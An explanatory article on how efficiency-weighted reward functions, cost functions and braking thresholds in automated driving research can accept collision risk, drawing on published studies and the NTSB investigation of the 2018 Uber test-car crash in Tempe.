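# Safety failures linked to speed and throughput objectives in automated driving and medical AI

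## How a preference for speed enters a safety-critical system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions, are safety-critical. So are many of the algorithms that hospitals and health insurers use to decide who gets care and for how long. The organisations that build and buy these systems usually also want them to save time or money, through shorter trips, fewer needless stops, earlier discharges or fewer hours of a specialist's work. Regulators, researchers and litigants have blamed these aims for harm to pedestrians and patients, in cases involving vehicles from Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla and algorithms used by insurers and hospitals. In several of those cases, investigators named other causes.

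Developers control such a system's behaviour through an objective, the quantity they build or train it to maximise or minimise. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, engineers write a reward function that scores each step. In planning and control, they write a cost function for the system to minimise. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats reward and cost as equivalent and adds that even perfect optimisation produces behaviour no better than the objective.

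A preference for speed can enter through a learned reward, a planner's cost function, the threshold at which an alarm sounds or a brake engages, or the targets an organisation sets for the people who work with the system. An objective, threshold or target is efficiency-weighted when it gives speed, throughput, smoothness or cost enough weight to override some risk of harm.

### The price of a collision

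Driving rewards are typically weighted sums, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The developer multiplies the score for each goal by a number and adds the results, so a gain in one goal can offset a loss in another. The reward in *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) is a typical example. It rises in proportion to the vehicle's speed towards the destination. It falls when the vehicle comes too close to other road users, and the penalty grows steeply as the gap shrinks below a safe margin. It also falls slightly for jerky motion, somewhat for drifting off the path, and sharply for moving near the stop line at a red light.

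Stripped to two terms, such an objective looks like this:

J = −(a × time) − (b × probability of harm)

Suppose a driving system tries to maximise a score, J, which falls by a for each second of delay and by b for each collision. The car approaches a crosswalk with a person at the kerb. Proceeding saves 6 seconds and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. If a is 1, proceeding gains 6 points and loses b ÷ 100,000 points on average, so the two balance when b is 600,000. The system therefore proceeds unless the developer has set the penalty for a collision above the penalty for 600,000 seconds of delay, which is just under seven days.

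The reward weights set a break-even point between speed and safety even if the developer never considered one. Developers commonly adjust the weights until the car seems to drive well. Eight teams that had published driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had tuned them by trial and error.

Converting everything to money, as Knox and colleagues suggest, gives a rough check on whether a trade-off between time and collisions is reasonable. They cite the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $11.6 million in 2020. If, for illustration, a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour and one in a hundred such crosswalk collisions kills, the 6 seconds are worth about 3 cents and the added risk of death about $1.16, so the car should wait. Treating a collision as equivalent to 600,000 seconds of delay values it at only about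 $3,300 at the same hourly rate. Nobody would notice the error by watching even a thousand crossings. A fleet that went ahead instead of waiting a million times would save about 1,670 hours and could expect ten collisions.

A reward function that penalises every moment of delay but penalises a collision only once can make crashing score better than waiting. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car trained by reinforcement learning whose route is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but the software loses points for every moment without progress, and over a long enough wait it loses more than it would by driving into the obstacle. If each second of delay loses 1 point and a crash loses 500, this happens once the expected wait exceeds 500 seconds. The paper argues that a heavier collision penalty may reduce the problem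 but not eliminate it, because a penalty applied only at impact doesn't cover the risky moves beforehand. Its own reward function penalises those moves as well. Other remedies include a safety gate, which gives no credit for progress until the car meets a safety condition, and a check of the indifference point, the crash risk at which a reward function gives driving and staying parked the same score.

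A planner's cost function uses the same arithmetic without the learning. The planner compares possible paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the cost combines risk, mobility and comfort, and the planner switches to a different cost function if no path stays within a maximum acceptable risk. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues observe in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) that the vehicle's designer mainly chooses the weights. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), however, a language model resets the planner's weights, which are whole numbers from 0 to 10, to suit the user's stated driving preference. A request to hurry could presumably change the weights this way.

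A planner can give safety a large weight and still leave a cyclist exposed if it counts only the risk to the people inside its own vehicle. Tolksdorf and colleagues report that most planners either count only the risk to the automated vehicle or assume that everyone faces the same risk. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that counted only its own vehicle's risk with one that averaged in the risk to other road users. The second planner increased the risk to its own vehicle by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3%. The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, so the exact figures may not carry over to real streets.

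### When to brake and when to treat

Some protective actions are all or nothing. An emergency brake engages or it stays off, and a doctor starts a treatment or withholds it. Two mistakes are possible, a needless action at cost C_false and a missed danger at cost C_miss. If the probability of danger is p, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false on average and holding back costs p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper course when p exceeds

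C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001) set out this rule for machine classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and concluded that it can be right to act as if a danger were real even when it probably is not. Medicine already had a version in Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). For example, doctors may treat for malaria on a modest suspicion because the disease can kill quickly, yet want near certainty before they start chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). The rule can also be used to infer from a threshold how much worse one error is considered than the other. In a worked example from *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats at a 5% probability of disease counts a missed case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

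This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule affects braking. A car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian and needs 16 metres to stop under hard braking. Its software estimates the probability that the pedestrian will be in its path as 1% at a distance of 45 metres, 10% at 30 metres, 40% at 15 metres and 70% at 7.5 metres. The penalty for missing a pedestrian stays at 1,000, and only the penalty for a needless stop changes.

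| Cost of a needless stop | Threshold for braking | Braking starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 45 m | Stops 29 m short |
| 100 | 9% | 30 m | Stops 14 m short |
| 500 | 33% | 15 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h |
| 1,000 | 50% | 7.5 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h |

The sensors, estimates and brakes are identical in every row. A developer can end up in the last row without choosing it. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and so use a 50% threshold by default, which treats a missed pedestrian and a needless stop as equally bad. False-alarm suppression, which delays or blocks a protective action because most past triggers of it were mistaken, can also postpone braking without anyone explicitly weighing the two errors.

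*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors, shows how much one such number can matter. Its rule for keeping a kidney in the normal allocation sequence depends on the ratio of the two costs, which the paper varies from 0.1 to 9 rather than fixing. As the ratio rises across that range, the probability required by the rule falls from 91% to 10%, while the prediction for each kidney stays the same.

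### Targets and proxies

An organisation can also introduce a preference for speed through its instructions to staff, without changing the software. Suppose that an algorithm accurately forecasts when each patient on a ward will be ready to go home. If managers judge the ward by how many patients leave on the forecast day, the forecast becomes a deadline. A nurse who sees a reason to keep a patient for one more night then has to justify departing from it. An auditor who examined only the algorithm would not find this problem.

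Targets of this kind usually rest on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, such as the cost of care in place of the need for care. A proxy can track the real goal well until people start optimizing for it, a principle known as Goodhart's law, which Knox and colleagues apply to driving rewards. This happens because a proxy can often be improved more easily than the thing it stands for. California, for example, requires companies that test automated cars to report miles per disengagement, the average distance between moments when the automation switches off or the safety driver takes over. Takeovers often prevent collisions, so a company that pressed its drivers to intervene less would report a better figure and might well have more crashes. Knox and colleagues distinguish this from a trade-off between two things people do care about, such as saving fuel and avoiding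 collisions. With correct weights, a wish to save fuel would hardly affect the number of collisions, because a crash is so much worse than using extra fuel.

### Why speed must count for something

Removing speed from the objective does not make a system safe. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a car that learns to drive with too little weight on progress may settle on never moving. It would avoid hitting anyone but could not take people to work or to a clinic. Similarly, a hospital that never discharged anyone would soon have no beds for emergencies, and its recovered patients would stay exposed to hospital infections.

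Excess caution can injure people on the road too. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an inquiry into sudden braking by Zoox robotaxis. It found that the cars had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, a class that includes pedestrians and cyclists. Three of the collisions caused injury. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles and stated that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA also investigated Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after three reports of rear-end collisions in which the car had braked hard in response to a road user approaching fast from behind. The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators found 10 collisions among 7,632 incidents, and that Cruise agreed to recall nearly 1,200 vehicles while disputing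 the need. These counts leave out any collisions that the same readiness to brake prevented, so a developer cannot use them to determine where to set the threshold. They do show that C_false is above zero and includes physical injury.

However, the trade-off between speed and safety is not fixed. Abouelazm and colleagues report that, in simulated intersections without traffic lights, their reward function cut collision rates by an average of 21% compared with earlier ones and also improved the cars' progress along their routes. Developers should look for such improvements before defending a risky setting as unavoidable for mobility. Someone must then justify any trade-off that remains. In transport, the justification is usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In medicine, teams can track a balancing measure,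 an outcome used to check that improving one thing has not made another worse.

### Tracing a harm back to an objective

A car may brake too late because its braking threshold was high, which would point to an efficiency aim, or because its software underestimated the danger. Someone watching from the pavement could not tell which. If the software in the braking example had mistaken the pedestrian for a shadow and kept its estimate of the danger at 0.1%, the car would not have stopped under any of the four settings.

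Human backup also makes it harder to attribute a crash to a single cause. When a test car carries an operator whose job is to take over, a crash may happen only if the car brakes late and the operator is looking elsewhere, so correcting either failure could prevent it.

A missing rule can be harder to distinguish from a preference for speed. The reward that Abouelazm and colleagues designed has no term for yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks, as they acknowledge. A car trained on it might drive through an occupied crosswalk and look hurried to a bystander, even though nobody had decided to put time ahead of pedestrians. The objective would still be at fault, because leaving out a goal amounts to indifference about it, but the fix would be to add a rule rather than lower the weight on speed.

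Researchers can separate these explanations by changing only the objective and holding everything else constant, as Abouelazm and Tolksdorf and their colleagues did in simulation, but many do not. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, and found that most reported their results in a way that left unclear whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from software that had failed to optimise it. The comparison is even harder after a crash on a public street. The developer may be able to replay the event with different weights, but outsiders seldom have the logs or the code.

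Claims that an efficiency aim caused harm therefore need a grade. The link is documented if the developer's or an investigator's own documents show it, inferred if someone reasons to it from the system's behavior, and alleged if a party to a dispute claims it. Zoox's recall statement documents the opposite kind of link, between excess caution and a risk of collision. The grade applies only to the causal link, so a claim that a preference for speed caused a death can rest on a plaintiff's complaint even when the death itself is undisputed. Grades can change, for instance when a court orders a company to hand over its internal targets.

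## Reward functions in driving research that accept collisions

Knox and colleagues made the most detailed check of how reward functions for driving penalize collisions, published first in 2021 and then in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They collected every publication on reinforcement learning for automated driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues devoted to automated driving, for a total of 19. They chose ten to study closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, its discounting of future rewards, the conditions that end a drive and the length of a time step, so they wrote to the researchers behind the papers. They could then estimate the total score of a drive that ends in a crash for nine of the ten.

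The method doesn't require any training or a car. A reward function gives a total score to any complete drive, so a researcher can describe two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way, add up the points for each and check whether the totals match that ranking. This comparison is one of the paper's eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a problem with the reward function. The other four give warnings, for example that the reward function omits an outcome people care about or counts the same outcome twice.

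### Points for driving style

Reinforcement learning is slow when the only feedback comes at the end of a trip. Engineers therefore often add points for behaviour they expect to lead to good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used it and thought that two more arguably did. The shaped rewards favoured staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping a distance from other vehicles or steering straight at all times, and one penalised changing lanes.

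Most of these habits are sensible, but each can be wrong in a critical situation. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. The standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning, which Knox and colleagues cite, advise designers to reward outcomes and let the software work out how to achieve them.

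Some forms of reward shaping provably leave the best way of driving unchanged, but they require the designer to write down the true reward separately from the hints that shaping adds. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of the eight separated the true reward from the hints or discussed such a guarantee. One of them, on a racing game, reported that its cars missed the best line around the track because the reward kept them in the middle.

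### A crash compared with a parked car

Knox and colleagues compared how nine reward functions scored two drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They presumed that any appropriate set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car, but only two of the functions ranked it higher, while the other seven favored the crash. They thought the publications they had not studied closely would probably split in a similar proportion.

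Rewarding distance can make crashing score higher than staying parked. Suppose a car earns 100 points spread evenly along its route and loses 40 for a collision. If it crashes halfway, it ends with 10 points, while a parked car has none. Distance is an odd measure of a passenger's benefit even when nobody crashes. Knox and colleagues point out that a service that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

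Such a reward favours driving on at some risk over waiting. If the view of a crosswalk is blocked, for instance, it favours going ahead at almost any level of danger, because even a collision scores higher than standing still. It does not encourage the car to seek out a crash, since arriving safely scores far higher than crashing.

### The indifference point

Ranking a crash below a parked car is a low bar, and a reward function can clear it while still tolerating a great many crashes. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before the reward function would favour leaving it parked. Write G for the total score of a drive and p for the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

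G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The indifference point, expressed as a crash risk, is 1 − p. To make it easier to compare with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted it into a distance. There are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the route, so

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

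If staying parked scores 0, completing a 10 km trip scores 100 and crashing halfway scores −50, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability of arriving, p, is 50/150, or one third. The number of arrivals per crash, p/(1 − p), is then 0.5. In three trips, such a car would on average arrive once and crash twice, covering 20 km at a rate of one crash every 10 km.

The same formula shows how large the penalty has to be. In this table only the score of the crashed trip changes.

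| Score of a trip that ends in a crash | Success rate needed to match staying parked | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | None: a certain crash still scores higher | No minimum |
| −50 | 33% | 10 |
| −1,000 | 91% | 105 |
| −100,000 | 99.9% | 10,005 |
| −10,000,000 | 99.999% | 1,000,005 |

A designer who wanted a million kilometres between crashes would have to set the crash penalty at about 100,000 times the reward for a completed trip. Few people would arrive at that ratio by adjusting weights until the car seemed to drive well.

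None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that benchmark by multiplying the crash rate of US drivers of that age by 37 to account for a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would have been acceptable. Knox and colleagues note that one of the nine came from the racing game and shouldn't be held to road standards. The result for the other eight would hold even if the benchmark were wrong by a factor of ten.

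These figures measure the collision risk the reward functions accept, which can differ from how often the trained cars crashed. They show that the designers set the penalty for a collision far too low for a public road, but not that this caused any particular simulated crash, since software that is still learning also crashes because it drives badly. The survey covered published research, not the software in commercial vehicles.

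### Why researchers keep the penalty small

A practical argument for lenient collision penalties is that a car crashes constantly when it starts learning. If the penalty is ten million points per crash, the software may learn to keep the car still, because driving at its current skill level would score worse. The car then gets no driving practice and doesn't improve.

Knox and colleagues answer that this problem can be avoided without setting a low penalty for collisions. Designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or add hints through one of the safe forms of reward shaping. Knox and colleagues also find the argument flawed because it makes the definition of good driving depend on the learner's skill. Whether a given penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car currently drives, so a penalty light enough for a beginner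 becomes too light as the car improves.

They propose setting the true penalty at a level suited to real roads, starting training with a smaller one and raising it step by step to the true value. The smaller penalty is then only a temporary aid to learning, and the finished car is optimized for the proper objective. They left it to later work to show by experiment that cars can learn under rewards that pass their checks.

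Tuning the weights by trial and error catches the most obvious faults, such as a car that drives in circles to collect points for progress. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they found no such blatant loopholes in the published rewards. However, the tuned reward may suit only the situations, learning algorithm and training length that the engineer used while tuning it.

### Training on a driving score

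Several recent projects train on a ready-made score in place of a hand-tuned sum. NAVSIM is a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. A planner receives camera images and information about the car's own motion, and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then plays out the plan while the other road users follow their recorded paths, whatever the car does. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

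PDMS = no-collision × drivable-area × (5/12 × progress + 7/12 × other qualities)

The no-collision factor is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0 if it causes one, or 0.5 in some cases. The drivable-area factor is 1 if the car stays on the road surface open to it and 0 if it leaves. The other qualities are comfort and time to collision, which measures whether the car is about to run into something. Papers usually report averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

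The two safety factors multiply everything else, so a plan that crashes scores 0 however much progress it makes. A car that stood still and got full marks on everything except progress would score 7/12, or 0.58. The score therefore passes the test that seven of the nine older reward functions failed.

It does less well on the indifference point. A perfect plan scores 1, standing still scores 0.58 and a crash scores 0, so going ahead and standing still have equal average scores when the chance of a crash within four seconds is 42%. A more typical choice is between a cautious plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and scores 0.917, and a bolder plan that makes all of it and scores 1 if nothing goes wrong. The bolder plan has the higher average score unless its chance of a crash exceeds 8.3%. Multiplying by a safety factor rules out credit for a crash that has happened, but the planner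 has to choose before the outcome is known.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, used this score as a training reward. They started with a planner based on a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text. The planner had learned to imitate human drivers but drove cautiously, tending to stop short of where a person would have been. They then trained it with a form of reinforcement learning that samples eight plans for each scene, scores them and makes those that beat the group's average more likely.

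Ye and colleagues compared a progress-seeking training stage, which they call "Run", with a "Walk" stage, whose reward depends on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and ending near the point the human driver reached. They also tested several combinations of the two. Three passes through the training data in the Run stage raised the progress score from 81.7 to 88.8, but the overall score fell from 87.8 to 85.7 because the car collided and left the road more often.

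| Training after imitation | No collision | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 94.8 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Walk only | 99.1 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both at once | 98.0 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Walk, then Run | 98.9 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Run, then Walk | 98.6 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

The no-collision score fell 5.2 points short of perfect after Run alone and 0.9 points short after Walk alone. The 5/12 weight on progress may have contributed to the difference, but a weighting error alone can't explain why the Run stage lowered the score it was training on. A competent optimiser with a badly weighted objective would have raised that score while making the driving worse, so the optimisation failed too.

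Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the order in which the planner learned. Progress was the easiest part of the score to improve, so the planner first learned to push forward. By the time training began to correct the collisions, the planner was searching only among aggressive plans. Training also kept the planner's existing rewards for other tasks, such as perceiving and predicting its surroundings, so the driving score was only part of the objective.

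*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the weighting. It trained a different planner directly on the same score, and this time the overall score rose, from 88.6 to 91.1. Progress went up from 82.0 to 87.2, and the car stayed on the road more reliably. But the planner also became slightly more likely to hit something, with its no-collision score falling from 98.7 to 98.2 and its time-to-collision score from 95.9 to 94.9. A score that trades progress against risk can rise despite such declines.

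Ye and colleagues also report testing a time-to-collision term in the Walk reward. It raised the no-collision score from 98.6 to 98.7 and the time-to-collision score from 95.5 to 96.0, but reduced progress from 88.9 to 86.9 and the overall score from 91.8 to 91.2. They judged the result over-conservative and left the term out. Their recommended recipe has the highest overall score in the table, but Walk alone and Walk followed by Run both had fewer collisions.

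These results all come from four-second simulations in which other road users couldn't react. The collisions reflect how the planners rank plans and are not estimates of crash rates on real roads.

### Safety gates

The Walk stage has a safety gate that gives no planning reward to a plan that fails the collision or drivable-area check. Sun and colleagues built a more graduated version that scores each plan in three steps.

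The simulator first checks whether the plan avoids an at-fault collision, stays on the road and keeps an acceptable time to collision. Call the result F, which is 1 if the plan passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. The reward function then adds a continuous safety score, S, between 0 and 1. It is higher when the car keeps larger margins and when any violation comes later, so that training can tell a near miss from a head-on crash. Progress, P, counts only if F is 1. With the weights that Sun and colleagues chose, the reward is

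R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P

An unsafe plan scores between 0 and 1 and a safe plan between 2 and 2.75, so even the slowest safe plan outscores the fastest unsafe one. In an experiment that started from the same planner, training with this reward gave the same progress score as training directly on PDMS, 87.2, without the collisions that direct training added. The no-collision and time-to-collision scores stayed at their original 98.7 and 95.9, and the overall score rose to 91.7.

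The result also depended on a round of corrections that Sun and colleagues gave the planner before the reinforcement learning. They collected plans that crashed or left the road, used the simulator to establish what went wrong and when, and searched a bank of human trajectories for a similar one that would have been safe in the same scene. The planner then learned to produce the diagnosis and the corrected path. When they skipped this round and applied the same gated reward to the original planner, it drove faster but crashed more, even though the reward strictly ranks safe plans above unsafe ones. Its no-collision score fell from 98.6 before reinforcement learning to 97.8 after, while its progress score reached 88.8.

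Part of the reason may be that a gate is applied to outcomes, while a planner has to choose based on probabilities. In the earlier choice between 80% progress and full progress, the full-progress plan gains only 0.05 points under the gated reward if it succeeds and loses more than 2 if it ends in a typical failure. It therefore breaks even at a crash risk of roughly 2%, compared with 8.3% under PDMS. A collision now counts about four times as much relative to progress, but the planner can still trade a small crash risk for more progress, at a rate the designer set by choosing the values 2, 1 and 0.25.

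*CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system from the Chinese carmaker Chery, used a gate in a more limited way. It kept PDMS as the reward and added a progress bonus only for plans with full marks for collisions, road area, time to collision and comfort. The bonus grew more slowly as progress approached its maximum. Further training with the bonus gave a PDMS of 88.84, compared with 88.74 for the same amount of training on PDMS alone. Doubling the bonus lowered the score to 88.72. Differences this small could easily be noise.

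They also tried a reward that explicitly penalized collisions and leaving the road. Neither of the two versions reduced the average of the two violations on the test scenes. Out of 12,146 scenes, one version reduced the number with a collision fault from 204 to 201 but increased the number with a drivable-area fault from 497 to 522. Penalizing harm more heavily during training does not ensure that the trained planner causes less of it in new scenes.

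Designers who use a gate still have to choose its criteria. Sun and colleagues included time to collision, while Ye and colleagues left it out because including it reduced progress. The Walk gate also accepts plans that earn only half the full collision score. Neither gate checks whether the car yields at a crosswalk.

### Priority orderings

A strict priority ordering also prevents progress from offsetting danger, because it doesn't add the goals together. The planner compares its options on the most important goal first and uses the next goal only to choose among the options that remain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) ranks five goals for a simulated car, from highest to lowest priority: safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), keeping clear of risky situations, lane keeping, progress, and comfort.

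Their software estimates a separate range of likely future rewards for each goal and each available action. At a junction it works down the list as follows:

1. It compares all the actions on safety and discards those that are clearly worse than another.
2. It compares the survivors on risk, and discards again.
3. It repeats this for lane keeping, progress and comfort.
4. It picks at random among the actions still left.

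If the safety comparison rules out a fast action, the system cannot choose it, however much progress it would make. The same filtering applies during training, so the progress estimates are never based on actions that a higher-priority goal has ruled out.

Moving nearly always adds a little risk, and the risk estimates are noisy, so applying the ordering strictly would give up a lot of progress for a negligible or nonexistent gain in clearance. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the car might not move at all. They therefore treat two actions as equal on a goal when their scores differ by less than a tolerance, and use the next goal to choose between them.

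They tested the method at intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and compared it with a standard learner that received a weighted sum of the same rewards. Each figure is an average over three training runs, each evaluated three times.

| Traffic density | Collision rate, weighted sum | Collision rate, ordering with tolerance 0.4 | Collision rate, ordering with tolerance 0.2 |
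|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 40.3% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 51.2% | 35.3% |

With the tighter tolerance, the share of trips completed successfully in the densest traffic rose from 43.4% to 63.7%. The car crashed less and arrived more often, so the weighted sum had reduced safety without improving mobility. A car that crashes in a third of its attempts is still far from fit for public roads, and these results are useful only for comparing methods.

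The tolerance now determines much of what the weights used to determine. At 0.4, the ordering hardly improved on the weighted sum in dense traffic. The method of comparing actions also matters. When the software compared actions by a single figure for the bad cases in each range of outcomes, the collision rate in the densest traffic rose to 73.8%, far worse than the weighted sum, even though the five goals and their order were the same. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that safety comes first unless they also know the tolerance and the method of comparison. Developers also choose the ranking itself. A variant that did not rank risk and lane keeping against each other did about as well in dense traffic, provided that the ordering also applied during training.

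### A cap on expected risk

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps speed and progress in the reward but moves risk into a separate account with a limit. If J is the expected reward of a way of driving, D its expected cost in risk and η the most risk the designer will allow, the task is to

maximise J, subject to D ≤ η

A common way to solve this is to train on J − λ × (D − η), where λ is a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts during training. λ rises when the car exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty for risk, and falls towards zero when the car is comfortably within it. The designer sets the acceptable level of risk and training finds the weight that achieves it, whereas a weighted sum fixes the trade-off between reward and harm in advance.

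The experiments described so far do not isolate the risk to pedestrians. The NAVSIM comparisons combine every collision in one score, and the CARLA intersections contained vehicles and static obstacles. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) designed a constrained learner to account for danger to people outside the car. They trained it in a simulator on recorded traffic from Waymo, the robotaxi company, that included vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

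The software predicts where each nearby road user will be and checks whether the car's planned path would overlap with theirs. If so, it calculates the probability of a collision from the distance between them and the uncertainty of the prediction. It then estimates the harm to each party from their sudden change in speed, which depends on both masses. If a 1,600 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The software multiplies probability by harm to get the risk to each party at each moment, and uses the highest value along the planned path.

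Li and Okhrin define a "selfish" cost that covers only the risk to the car, so it would give almost no weight to the pedestrian in this example. Their preferred cost combines the average risk to everyone involved, a penalty for unequal risk, and a term for the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. They report that the resulting agent reduced this combined risk compared with baseline methods while maintaining its driving performance.

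The reward on its own would fail the test from Knox and colleagues. The car gets 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A parked car gets nothing for speed or progress. Driving and staying parked score equally on the terminal rewards alone when 62.5% of trips end with the car hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Nearly all the protection must therefore come from the cap, and a developer who reused the reward without the cap would have a dangerous car.

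Setting the cap and weighting the three parts of the cost are decisions about acceptable harm that no algorithm can make. Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally but note that a designer could count pedestrians and cyclists more heavily. To assure the safety of automated driving, some developers instead use formal safe-distance rules, which restrict what the car may do in each situation.

An expected cost is also an average, which can hide rare dangers. If the limit is 0.001 per trip, a car could meet it while running a risk of 1 on one trip in a thousand and none on the others. Li and Okhrin found that the cost during training was usually close to zero with occasional spikes, so they made the software revisit surprising moments more often. That helps it learn from dangerous encounters, but the limit still applies to the average.

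Their simulated car also had an advantage over a real one because it received accurate information about everyone around it. Its forecasts of pedestrians and cyclists came from the paths those people took in the recordings, with some random error added. A real car has to identify people itself and predict where they will go next.

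## The Uber test car that delayed braking in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm.

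The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is its final report on the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own developmental automated driving system (ADS). It was on a test route that the fleet had driven about 50,000 times. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

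### How the software lost track of her

To predict an object's movement, the software first classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then combined the object's past positions with a goal that depended on the class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

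Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and started again as if the object had just appeared. A single position doesn't reveal a speed or a direction. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, and this is how the software interpreted her, according to the data that the NTSB obtained from ATG:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
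|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown (lidar, a laser sensor) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
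| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The lost history explains why the software kept predicting that she would stay where she was, but not its other wrong predictions. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist normally would. Keeping her past positions might therefore not have been enough without a correct classification.

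ATG had also not programmed the software to treat pedestrians away from a crosswalk as having the goal of crossing the road. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. ATG trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The NTSB concluded that ATG had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

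At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software misclassified Herzberg as a stationary object and plotted a path to the right of her. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved into that path, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

### Action suppression

ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than the software was allowed to use. The software could not decelerate the car at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), although Tempe police found that the car could reach about 9 m/s² on that road. Jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, could not exceed 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At that rate, the car would need 1.4 seconds to go from a steady speed to its maximum permitted braking, longer than the time left when the software recognised the danger.

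In an emergency the software followed a procedure called action suppression:

1. It suppressed its planned braking for one second, without alerting the operator.
2. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over.
3. If the hazard remained and the car could still avoid a collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed.
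4. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within the limits, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard merely to reduce the force of the impact.

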